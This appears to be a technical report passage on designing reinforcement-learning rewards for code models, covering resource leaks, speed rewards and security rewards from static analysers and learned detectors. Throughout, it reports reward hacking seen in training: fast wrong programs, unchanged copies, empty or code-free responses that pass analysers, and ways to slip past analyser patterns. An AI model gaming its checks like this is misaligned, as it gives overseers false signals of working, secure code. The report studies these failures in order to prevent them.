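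The later requests must stay hidden while the model writes the first program, or it can build the extension in advance. If they are too predictable, the model may learn to fill its programs with code that prepares for changes most users will never request. Real project histories contain many later changes, but their tests often call functions inside the original code, so a program with a different internal design would fail them. Orlanski and colleagues avoided this by writing all their problems by hand and testing only external behavior, an approach that is hard to scale to a million tasks.

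Even with good tasks, what counts as easy to change depends on the agent that extends the code. An agent that can read a whole program in seconds needs clear names, short functions and helpful comments less than a person does. If people will maintain the code, people have to provide the held-out check. For instance, they could make the same change to programs from both kinds of training while someone records how long it takes and how often they break something.

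## Speed, memory and the release of resources

Speed and memory use are much easier to measure than maintainability. The sandbox that runs a program's tests can also record the program's running time and peak memory. A reward based only on test results leaves these measurements out.

Leaks are harder to detect. A program leaks when it takes a resource, such as an open file, network connection, block of memory or lock, and never releases it. The operating system cleans up after each test, so a leak usually does no harm during testing, and timing the test won't reveal it.

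### How a leak passes its tests

This C function reads a port number from a settings file:

```c
int read_port(const char *path) {
    int port = -1;
    FILE *f = fopen(path, "r");
    if (f == NULL) return -1;
    fscanf(f, "%d", &port);
    return port;    /* the file is still open */
}
```

The function should call `fclose(f)` before it returns. Without that line, each call leaves one more file open. A Unix process starts with three open files, for input, output and error messages. Linux commonly limits a process to 1,024 open files.

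| Calls so far | Open files | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the test) | 6 | correct |
| 1,000 | 1,003 | correct |
| 1,021 | 1,024 | correct |
| 1,022 | 1,024 | −1, because the file won't open |

A server that calls this function once a second fails after about 17 minutes. Network connections count towards the same limit, so the server also stops accepting new connections, and the first error message may come from code unrelated to the settings file. Restarting the server prevents the failure for only another 17 minutes. The three-call test would give the same reward to a version that included the missing line.

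Error-handling code can also leak resources. A function might close its file after a successful read but return early without closing it if the contents are malformed. A test with a malformed file would check only that the function returns −1, so the function would pass despite the leak.

### Leaks and memory errors in generated code

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks and ran the static analyser SonarQube on the results. The three researchers work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube. Java frees unused memory automatically but relies on the program to close files and connections promptly, and SonarQube's rule S2095 flags programs that may fail to do so. The paper gives counts for three of the models; the last column is this report's calculation.

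| Model | S2095 findings | Lines of code | Findings per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 | 370,816 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 209,994 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 50 | 196,927 | 25.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the most findings largely because it wrote the most code. It still produced only about one finding for every 82 tasks. The rate must be higher among programs that open a resource, since some tasks don't require opening one, but Sabra and colleagues don't report that rate.

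In their comparison of Sonnet 4 with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model passed more tests (77.0% against 72.5%), but its resource-management bugs roughly doubled, from about 30 to more than 60, while the amount of code grew by only 29%. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and the bug counts include programs that failed their tests.

C programmers have to manage memory by hand. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 past changes to eight open-source C projects, with one attempt at each. They then ran a static analyser on the models' patches and the original human ones.

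| Finding | Human | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of memory after freeing it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Freeing the same memory twice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Possible use of a null pointer | 23 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

These figures don't show that the models handle memory worse than people do. The counts in the first two rows are tiny, and the human patches have the most findings in the third. The analyser could also find less in the models' patches, because many did not compile and Qwen3-Coder's were empty or incomplete for 44 changes.

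GPT-4o's patches passed the project's test suite in 124 cases, but Chong and colleagues inspected its work by hand and judged only 60 patches correct in the projects that had tests. At least 64 patches therefore passed without doing what the task required. The researchers explain that projects often fix a bug without adding a test for it. In one case, a data-structure library called libhl leaked memory when an operation failed, because the code did not release two neighbouring items that it no longer needed. The human fix released both, but GPT-4o's patch released only one, so part of the leak remained.

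Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed. They found that generated code often lacks basic memory-safety checks, which can exhaust resources. Their sample cannot be used to estimate how often working programs have the same fault. None of these three studies covers the agents of late 2026, which can run an analyser on their own code before they submit it.

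### Correct programs with very different costs

*Correctness isn't Efficiency* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the waste would be easy to measure. The task is to find the largest value in every window of k consecutive numbers. One correct program lists all the windows and then takes the maximum of each. Another stores only the positions that could still hold a maximum, and there are never more than about k of these.

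With ten numbers and a window of three, the list of windows contains 24 values, which use a negligible amount of memory. With a million numbers and a window of 1,000, it contains about a billion values, which use about 8 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For the same input, the other program's working list has only about 1,000 entries.

Rajput and colleagues had 11 models write five programs per problem and recorded the memory use of those that passed. Memory use differed substantially between correct programs for the same problem. The differences grew when the models' output was sampled more randomly, even though this often also improved the pass rate.

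The measure scales every memory curve to a peak of 1, so it compares only the curves' shapes, and a program that needs 8 gigabytes can look identical to one that needs 8 megabytes. It also replaces each point on the curve with the highest value so far, which removes noise from Python's memory management but hides whether the program ever frees memory. The results therefore show that correct programs differ in how their memory use changes over time, but not how much memory they waste or whether they leak.

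Models that do better on tests don't necessarily write more efficient code. *EffiBench-X*, a benchmark in six programming languages, finds that models often write correct programs but consistently fall short of human experts on efficiency. In *TRACE* (2025), which covers translation between programming languages, models with higher pass rates tended to write programs that were slower (a correlation of −0.54) but used memory more efficiently (0.57). Evidently one can improve while the other gets worse, so rewarding only speed or only memory use doesn't ensure both. *BEST*, a benchmark of 440 tasks, measures both because earlier efficiency tests concentrated on speed.

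### Turning speed into a reward

A speed reward needs a correctness gate, a rule that speed counts only if the program works. It also needs a scale, since saving one second means little on a task that takes an hour and a great deal on one that takes two seconds. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, short for reinforcement learning from performance feedback, provide both. Each of their tasks comes with a slow working program, the baseline, and a fast version by an expert. The training system scores a new program as follows:

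1. If the program fails, its reward depends on how far it got: −0.05 if the model's answer contains no usable program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it gives a wrong answer.
2. If the program passes every test, the system compares its running time $T_c$ with the baseline's time $T_b$ and the expert's time $T_r$. The main part of the reward is the fraction of the gap that the program closes, kept between 0 and 1:

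$$\frac{T_b-T_c}{T_b-T_r}$$

3. The system adds 0.16 if the program beats the baseline and 0.10 if it matches or beats the expert.
4. It raises any total below 0.15 to 0.15, so that the slowest correct program still earns more than any wrong one.

Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2.

| New program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer after 1 second | 0.10 |
| Correct in 12 seconds | 0.15 |
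| Correct in 10 seconds | 0.15 |
| Correct in 6 seconds | 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66 |
| Correct in 2 seconds | 1.00 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 1.26 |

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six languages and tested it on 306 others. For comparison, they trained the same model with a pass/fail reward and with a simple reward for running time.

| Training | Correct | Correct and faster than baseline | Share of correct programs no faster than baseline |
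|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Tests only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 36.6% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 15.0% |

After test-only training, 36.6% of the correct programs were no faster than the program the model had started from, compared with 15.0% after RLPF. The prompt always asked for the fastest possible program, so it can't explain the difference. The untrained model's figure was 26.5%, but the rise to 36.6% under test-only training is weaker evidence because the untrained model solved only 34 tasks.

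Beating the baseline is a low bar, though. Of RLPF's 142 faster programs, 27 beat it by less than 5%. Counting those as no faster would raise RLPF's share of programs no faster than the baseline from 15% to 31%, although the test-only share might rise too. The fraction of the gap to the expert that a program closes is a better guide. By Jing and colleagues' figures, the average correct program closes 71% of that gap after RLPF and 58% after test-only training, a smaller but still useful advantage.

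They also trained each version only once. Removing the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered the share of correct programs from 54.6% to 39.9%. Such a small bonus, given only to excellent programs, seems unlikely to affect correctness that much, so some of the differences between versions probably reflect variation between runs. The test tasks are also not very independent, since 143 of the 306 come from ten families of similar tasks.

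The improvement carried over only slightly to other problems. On EffiBench-X, the RLPF model's programs ran 3.9% faster than the untrained model's. Their memory use, summed over the running time, improved by 4.3%, which is roughly what the shorter running time alone would produce.

### Timing noise and time limits

A program's running time varies between runs because other work on the same machine can slow it down. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) timed unchanged programs again on the machines used for training. The programs' ranking against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average.

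GRPO can turn small errors of this kind into large ones. Suppose eight correct programs are as fast as the baseline, but four are measured as slightly faster by chance. Under RLPF's rules, those four earn just over 0.16 and the others 0.15. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives those four advantages of about +1 and the others about −1. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) also warns that GRPO magnifies errors in efficiency rewards, and recommends algorithms that are less sensitive to them. Chambon and colleagues keep GRPO but don't divide by the standard deviation.

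Their model writes solutions to programming-contest problems from scratch. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a fluctuation of a few hundredths of a second could change which program looked faster. They also generated 352,740 tests with larger inputs, ran them on separate machines, and trained only on problems where human solutions differed enough in speed.

A time limit can enter the reward before, during or after the tests run. The table compares a good setting of each kind on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of attempts that were correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions.

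| Where speed enters | Rule | Correct | Correct and in faster half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Pass the tests, including the large ones | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Before the run | Use only large tests that people's programs finish in under 2 seconds on average | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| During the run | Stop each large test after 0.5 seconds | 47.3% | 29.4% |
| After the run | Require a ranking in the fastest 30% of human solutions | 46.2% | 31.3% |

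All three approaches work about equally well, but each depends on its settings. When the researchers kept only large tests that human-written programs finish in under 0.1 seconds, the tests were too easy to separate fast programs from slow ones, and the last figure was 20.2%. Limits based on the times of the faster human programs on each test were so strict that few attempts succeeded. Many groups of attempts therefore gave the model nothing to learn from, and correctness suffered.

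Ranking after the run also helped larger models. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the share of correct programs in the faster half to 71%, from 48% with a test-only reward on the same improved tests. On CWM, a Meta model of the same size, the share rose from 50% to 72%.

Chambon and colleagues write that correctness held steady, which is true compared with training on the original tests. Compared with training on the improved tests, the larger Qwen model's correctness fell from 60.0% to 55.7%. A gentler reward, which gave some credit to correct but slow programs, avoided nearly all of this loss, keeping correctness at 59.6%. However, it produced fewer attempts that were both correct and in the faster half, 36.3% against 39.6% with the stricter reward.

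### Fast wrong programs and safe copies

If a reward adds separate scores for correctness and speed, a program that just prints 0 and stops can earn credit for speed without solving anything. Chambon and colleagues used such a reward, and the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness fell to 35.8%. When they rewarded speed alone, the model stopped producing correct programs.

Making correctness a condition for any speed credit solved this problem. With that condition in place, 29.8% of attempts fell in the faster half when the speed reward was yes-or-no, compared with 24.3% when it was continuous. The researchers suggest that coarser scores filter out some of the timing noise before it reaches the model.

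When the task is to speed up an existing program, a model can also score easily under a correctness gate by copying the program unchanged, because the copy is always correct. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite slow C++ programs. A wrong program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speedup, so a copy earned 1 and a program three times as fast earned 3. They measured time in a simulated processor to rule out timing noise.

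At first, 74.4% of the model's attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster than the original code, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO, the model soon learned to copy the original. More than 98% of its attempts were then correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts at a problem was, on average, no faster than the original.

For example, a group of 16 attempts might contain 11 wrong programs with a reward of 0, four copies with a reward of 1, and one program that is three times as fast, with a reward of 3. The average reward is 7/16, or about 0.44, so each copy scores 0.56 above average and the fast program 2.56. Together, the four copies get almost as much reinforcement as the fast program. Most groups would not contain a fast program, and in those groups the copies get all the positive reinforcement.

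Ramasubramanian and colleagues' method, TailRL, changes how rewards become advantages. At each reward level τ, it divides one unit of credit equally among the attempts that exceed that level:

$$\omega_i=\int_0^{r_i}\frac{d\tau}{\#\{j:r_j>\tau\}}$$

In the example, five programs share the credit for levels between 0 and 1, so each gets 0.2. The fast program also gets all the credit between 1 and 3, which brings its total to 2.2. Subtracting the average, 0.19, leaves each copy with 0.01 and the fast program with 2.01.

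With this change, the model kept generating risky rewrites. More of its attempts failed than under GRPO, but the average reward rose to 2.92, and on average the best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original.

RLPF discourages copying more simply, by giving a copy of the original program a reward of only 0.15. Suppose an expert-level rewrite is five times as fast as the original. Under a plain speedup reward, attempting it has a higher expected reward than copying only if the attempt succeeds more than 20% of the time. Under RLPF, a success rate of just over 4% is enough, provided that failed attempts at least run to the end. Chambon and colleagues avoid the problem because their model has no program to copy.

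### Rewarding the release of resources

These three training methods reward speed and don't penalize leaks, so their results don't show how a model would respond to a reward for releasing resources. A speed reward might even make leaks slightly more common, because closing files and freeing memory take time and bring no benefit in a short test.

Existing tools called sanitizers, which add checks to a program when it is compiled, could supply such a reward. AddressSanitizer, for C and C++, stops a program that uses memory after freeing it or frees the same memory twice. LeakSanitizer reports memory that a program never freed and can no longer reach. Both slow programs down, so a developer would need to measure speed in a separate run.

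The testing software could count the files and connections the process has open before and after the calls. In the `read_port` example, the count rises from three to six, so even the three-call test would find the leak. The testing software could also lower the limit on open files. With a limit of ten, the eighth call fails. These tests should include inputs that cause errors, because leaks often go unnoticed in those cases.

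Some programs keep resources open on purpose. A web application may hold five database connections ready for reuse, and a before-and-after count would wrongly include them as leaks. Comparing the counts after 10 calls and after 100 avoids this, since the application still holds five connections while `read_port` has gone from 10 leaked files to 100.

The reward would still need a correctness gate, because a program could avoid leaking files by never opening them. It could also miss some leaks, because LeakSanitizer doesn't report memory that a program can still reach. A program could keep everything it allocates in an ever-growing list and pass the check, but a server running that code would eventually run out of memory. To find out whether training had reduced leaks, a developer could run the model's programs for several hours under realistic traffic, including failed requests, and check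 whether memory use and the number of open files keep rising.

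## Rewards from static analysers and learned vulnerability detectors

To make security part of the reward, a developer needs an automatic way to tell vulnerable programs from safe ones. The developer can attack each program, but somebody has to write the attacks. Examining the program's text takes less work, and a single checker can serve thousands of tasks. The checker can be a static analyser with fixed rules or a language model trained to recognize vulnerabilities.

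### How REAL scores a program

The detector that Yao and colleagues built for REAL traces outside input to dangerous calls. It first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes it easy to work out which value reaches which line. In program A, a path runs from `name` to `query` to `db.execute(query)`. In program B, `name` also reaches the `execute` call, but as a separate parameter, which the detector counts as a safeguard.

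The analysis accounts for the order of statements but doesn't distinguish between different calls to the same function. Yao and colleagues found this sufficient for short, self-contained programs. CodeQL, a widely used analyser from GitHub, was "unexpectedly ineffective" on their SecCodePLT+ tasks.

The quality reward is all-or-nothing, as it was with MyPy, so a model gets no credit for removing one of two vulnerabilities. The full reward is a weighted sum:

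$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{quality}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}}$$

Here r_function is the share of tests passed, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to quality. A program that doesn't run gets a reward of −1 instead, as in the test-only training runs. Yao and colleagues say they average the two rewards, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

With α = 0.5, a secure program that fails every test earns the same reward (0.5 + 0) as an insecure program that passes every test (0 + 0.5). A function that returns the same invented phone number for everybody therefore scores the same as program A. A function that always returns an empty list scores higher than program A, because it gives the right answer for Carol, who isn't in the database.

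The table compares the sum with two alternatives, a product and a gate. The product multiplies the quality reward by the share of tests passed. The gate is the same as the sum, except that a program gets the security half only if it passes every test.

| Program | Tests passed | Secure | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program B (parameterized query) | 3 of 3 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
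| Program A (pasted query) | 3 of 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Always returns an empty list | 1 of 3 | yes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Always returns an invented number | 0 of 3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pasted query on the wrong column | 1 of 3 | no | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Program B gets the highest reward under all three rules. The rules differ in what they reward before the model can write program B, and in what the model will end up writing on tasks where it never can. The sum and the product reward the empty list more than program A, while the gate does the opposite. Somebody who thinks a working but vulnerable program is worse than a useless one might prefer the product, but the product also gives program A the same reward as the pasted query on the wrong column. A model that hasn't yet discovered parameterized queries would learn nothing from comparing those two.

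Lowering α makes the sum behave more like the gate. At α = 0.25, program A earns 0.75 and the empty list 0.50. In general, a secure program with pass rate p earns more than an insecure one that passes every test if p is greater than (1 − 2α)/(1 − α). This threshold is two-thirds at α = 0.25 and zero at α = 0.5.

The gate also has a drawback, because programs that fail the tests get no feedback about security. The untrained 0.5B model passes the tests on only 12.8% of SecCodePLT+ tasks, so at first the gate would withhold the security reward from about 87% of its programs. A stricter gate, which rewards only programs that pass both the tests and the security check, would reward 3.7% of them. In GRPO, roughly three-quarters of all groups of eight would then contain no rewarded program.

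One of Yao and colleagues' examples shows how the sum can help here. Early in training on SafeSQL, the 0.5B model pastes values into a query and requires both of two conditions when the task asks for either. Later it uses a parameterized query but still gets the conditions wrong, so the gate would have given it no reward for security at that stage. By the end, the query is parameterized and its conditions are correct.

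Few studies compare these rules directly. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and defending models against each other, uses a gate made of executed checks and reports that a hand-weighted sum performed no better.

### What the combined reward achieved

Yao and colleagues' early quality-only run, which ended in empty programs and comments, used tasks from the Purple Llama security benchmark.

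Their main experiments compare the combined reward with a security-only reward and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct, secure solutions. The first three columns of results are for the combined reward, and the last three give the joint pass rate for the alternatives.

| Tasks | Model size | Pass tests | Pass detector | Pass both | Pass both: untrained | Pass both: security reward only | Pass both: supervised |
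|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 58.5% | 79.9% | 39.6% | 3.7% | 7.3% | 45.7% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 73.8% | 84.8% | 60.4% | 11.0% | 12.2% | 45.7% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 11.0% | 28.7% | 46.3% |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 76.5% | 89.4% | 69.4% | 20.0% | 35.3% | 55.3% |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 84.7% | 100% | 84.7% | 27.1% | 55.3% | 68.2% |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 58.8% | 63.5% | 72.9% |

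On SafeSQL, the combined reward raised joint pass rates to between 69% and 86%, from below 6% with test-only training. Correctness fell only slightly, with the 7B model passing the tests on 85.9% of tasks, against 87.1% with the test-only reward. The smallest model lost more correctness on SecCodePLT+, where its functional pass rate was 58.5% instead of 73.2%. Supervised fine-tuning also beat the combined reward there, but it needs a secure solution to every training task, while the reward needs only tests and a detector.

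With the security-only reward, every SafeSQL program passed the detector at all three model sizes. Functional pass rates were only one to six points below those of the untrained models, so these runs did not end in empty programs. The penalty of −1 may have prevented that outcome, since a test that calls a missing function crashes.

As with MyPy, the detector that supplied the reward also produced these scores, so a score of 100% means only that the detector found no dangerous path in any of the programs.

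### A security term that never changes

A security reward can also fail by giving every program the same score. *SecureCodeRL* trained a 1.3B DeepSeek model on programming-contest problems, with a reward of 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a security score from the analyser Bandit. In a pilot evaluation of four versions of the model on 20 problems each, Bandit reported no issues in any program.

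The security score was therefore always 1 and added the same 0.4 to every reward, so it did not favour any program over another. If the programs written during training were as clean as those in the evaluation, the security term had no effect on what the model learned.

One reason is the choice of tasks. A contest program typically reads some numbers and prints others, without touching a database, a password or the operating system. Another is that between 40% and 85% of each version's programs were not valid Python but still counted as clean, so a clean report may mean only that there was little to analyse. In a larger comparison of untrained models in the same paper, StarCoder2-7B produced valid code on 20.2% of problems and clean code on 99.7%. DeepSeek-6.7B produced valid code much more often, on 83.4% of problems, but had a lower clean rate of 96.3%.

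A developer can check for this problem before training by sampling several programs for each task and counting the tasks on which the analyser's verdicts differ. Under GRPO, the model can learn about security only from those tasks.

### Tasks and a detector built from real vulnerabilities

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* presents SecCoderX, a framework that starts with programming tasks likely to produce vulnerable code. To create these tasks, its developers took vulnerable code from public datasets of past security fixes. For each piece, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to list several kinds of project in which such code might occur, then to write a task for each project that would tend to lead to the same weakness. A vulnerable SQL query, for instance, might lead to one task about a login service and another about a reporting tool. This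 produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness and five programming languages.

The developers also trained their own detector, because many analysers are slow, cover few types of weakness or require code that compiles. They started with Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages:

1. The model imitated explanations by GPT-4.1, which describe what a piece of code does, list the weaknesses it might have, and check each one.
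2. The model judged further examples and earned a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, with GRPO as the training algorithm.

Each SecCoderX task is designed to provoke a specific weakness. The detector's input identifies that weakness, so the detector only has to check for that one. Including this information raised its average precision across four benchmarks from 53.97% to 59.37% and its average recall from 78.84% to 81.20%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the detector flags.

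The detector scores slightly better than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined measure of precision and recall, but its precision is only 59%. At these averages, if half of a set of programs were vulnerable, the detector would flag 81% of the vulnerable ones and about 56% of the safe ones.

On PrimeVul, one of the four benchmarks, the detector's recall was 80.69% and its precision 50.29%. *SBVUL* (2026) describes that test set as 435 vulnerable functions, each paired with its repaired version, so flagging functions at random would give a precision of 50%. The reported figures imply that the detector flagged about 81% of the vulnerable functions and 80% of the repaired ones. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced PrimeVul, had already found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no better than guessing on these pairs.

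The pairs are an especially hard test because a vulnerable function and its repair may differ by a single line. Programs that a model samples for one training task often differ more, as programs A and B do. The detector was more precise on the other three benchmarks, particularly on R2Vul (72.66%), whose dataset supplied the examples for the detector's second stage of training.

### Length and structure in place of tests

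SecCoderX has no functional tests, since writing them for 24,000 varied tasks would be expensive. Closeness to the starting model's own program stands in for them. Besides length, the developers compare the programs' syntax trees, which represent how statements and expressions fit together. The full reward is

$$r=r_{\text{fmt}}+r_{\text{vul}}+r_{\text{len}}+r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{ast}})$$

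- r_fmt is 1 if the model presents its code in the right format and 0 otherwise.
- r_vul is 2 if the detector finds the program secure and 0 otherwise.
- r_len is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original. It falls to −0.5 for programs that are between 30% and 50% shorter, and to −2 for anything outside those limits.
- r_ast is the structural similarity, from 0 to 1.

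The last term works like a product, so a secure program earns a high reward only if its length is acceptable. The examples below all have the right format.

| New program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Secure, similar length, structural similarity 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 2 |
| Insecure, 60% longer | −1 |
| Empty | −3 |
| Secure, 60% longer, keeps all of the original structure | −7 |

The formula handles empty programs well, but the bottom row shows an odd side effect. When the length score is negative, the last term becomes a penalty that grows with similarity. For example, if a secure version of a five-line function keeps all five lines and adds three to check the input, it earns −7, less than an empty program and far less than the insecure original.

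The developers tested three models on two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CWEval. They scored each program's functionality from 0 to 1, set the score to 0 if the program was insecure, and called the average the effective safety rate. They also tested two earlier methods, SafeCoder, which trains a model to imitate secure code, and ProSec, which trains a model to prefer repaired code over vulnerable code.

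| Model | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

The developers report a gain of about 10% for SecCoderX and losses of 14% to 54% for the earlier methods. These are relative changes. In percentage points, SecCoderX gained 2.0 to 3.5 and the earlier methods lost 2.8 to 15.4. The losses came mainly from broken functionality, which a benchmark that measures only security would not detect.

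SecCoderX's gain averaged 4.4 points on CyberSecEval, where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged functionality by reading the code, but only 1.5 points on CWEval, which runs tests. CodeLlama's effective safety rate fell by almost a point on CWEval.

The measures of length and structure miss many errors. A program that searches the wrong column can have exactly the same length and structure as program B, and confusing two variables doesn't affect the similarity score, which ignores names. The original program may also be wrong, in which case a correct solution with a different structure gets a lower reward than a faithful copy of the error. This reward provides little incentive to improve correctness, and average functionality scores after training with it stayed within 2.4 points of the untrained models'.

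Removing the structural similarity term lowered the 7B Qwen model's functionality score by 5.6 points, so the term did protect functionality to some extent. But without it, the model's code was secure more often, and the effective safety rate, the developers' main measure, rose by half a point.

### Rewarding individual tokens

All the rewards so far give a whole program one score, although a vulnerability often sits in a single line. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) try to direct the reward to the relevant tokens. After the policy writes a program, a second model, the teacher, marks the tokens that make it secure, such as those in a check on the length of an input. Each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If the teacher also finds vulnerabilities, it sets a penalty based on their number and severity, and the training system divides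 that penalty equally among all the program's tokens. The system adds both amounts to a score from an ordinary reward model.

Only the bonus is local. The penalty applies to safe and dangerous lines alike, so it doesn't show the model where the mistake is. The bonus grows with the amount of protective code. Suppose each marked token adds 0.05 points and a vulnerability subtracts 2 in total. A program with 60 marked tokens and one vulnerability gets 3 − 2 = 1, while a safe program that needs only 10 marked tokens gets 0.5. A policy could exploit this by adding redundant checks.

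Quan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on examples of finding and repairing vulnerabilities, then applied reinforcement learning with PPO.

| Training | CWEval (C and C++), working and secure | CodeLMSec, secure | CyberSecEval, secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning and PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
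| Fine-tuning and PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary PPO made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on all three benchmarks, while PPO with token rewards improved it. Quan and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary PPO to its lack of an explicit security objective. If they are right, the comparison shows that security feedback helps, but not that feedback on each token works better than feedback on the whole program. Testing that would require a run in which the same teacher gives each program a single score. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on how well the teacher can assess security.

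### When writing no code is the safest answer

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a different form of the empty-program problem. Its reward is 1 for a response that passes every check that applies to it and 0 otherwise. On security tasks, the main check is Amazon's analyser CodeGuru. The model learned to leave code out of its responses, because the analyser cannot find a vulnerability in a response without code.

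Liu and colleagues couldn't forbid responses without code, because they also wanted the model to refuse requests for malicious code. They gave responses to security tasks a reward of 1 for secure code, 0.8 for no code, and 0 for insecure code. Writing code therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the code has more than an 80% chance of passing the analyser. Before training, their 14B model produced secure code for 47.9% of the prompts that rival teams had written to attack PurpCode, so at first refusing would often have earned a higher reward.

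The trained model remained willing to help, though. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding programming requests that it answered with secure code rose from 83.9% to 97.3%. Other training tasks probably helped, since they included ordinary coding problems with tests and basic security questions on which a refusal received no reward.

The results depend heavily on how the benchmark measures security. The table shows the 14B model's results before training, after a first stage in which it learned security rules by imitation, and after reinforcement learning.

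| Benchmark | How it checks programs | Untrained | Rules learned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval (Python) | runs the program, also uses CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The model nearly eliminated the vulnerabilities that an analyser detects on CodeLMSec. Reinforcement learning added nothing to the first stage on CWEval, which also requires programs to work. All the reported scores on this part of CWEval are multiples of 4%, which suggests that it has 25 tasks and that the trained model solved only one more than the untrained model. A benchmark this small could miss a moderate improvement, but not one as large as on CodeLMSec. The gap between the two benchmarks is even wider for the SafeCoder version of the same model, which scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec and 20.0%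 on CWEval.

### How missed flaws and false alarms affect training

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) measured how often two common analysers are wrong. Human reviewers examined 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for a task associated with one type of weakness, and found that weakness in 39%. The analyser Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%, but its ratings of individual programs often differed from theirs. The counts below are reconstructed from the rounded percentages.

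| Analyser | Secure, rated clean | Secure, flagged | Vulnerable, flagged | Vulnerable, rated clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 588 | 71 | 143 | 278 |
| Semgrep | 449 | 210 | 227 | 194 |

An analyser returns the same result for the same code every time, so training can't average out these errors as it could random ones, and they push the policy in a consistent direction. Suppose the ideal update treated all 1,080 programs as answers to one task and rewarded only a clean report. It would eventually eliminate every flagged program and keep the others in their original proportions. The secure share would rise from 61% to 68% with CodeQL as the reward, or to 70% with Semgrep, although the analyser would rate every remaining program clean.

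Real training could do better than this if avoiding flagged vulnerabilities teaches the model to avoid others. It could also do worse, because the model may learn new ways to escape detection. If a rule matches only queries built with a plus sign, a program can join the same text another way and remain just as vulnerable.

*SPLASH* (2026) points out that analysers are good at finding dangerous code that is present, such as a query built by joining strings, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern to match. Even program B gives anybody's phone number to anybody who calls the function. That is fine in a public directory but a serious flaw in a medical database, and nothing in the function's text shows which one it belongs to.

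In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on solutions to SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with its own security tests. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. A reward based on these analysers would have treated nearly all of those programs as secure.

Lunghi and colleagues also used analysers to guide models as they wrote code, without training them. On tasks chosen because they tend to trigger analyser alerts, this guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. The researchers also assessed security separately, using a language model whose judgments they had validated against human ones, and found a significant gain in only two comparisons.

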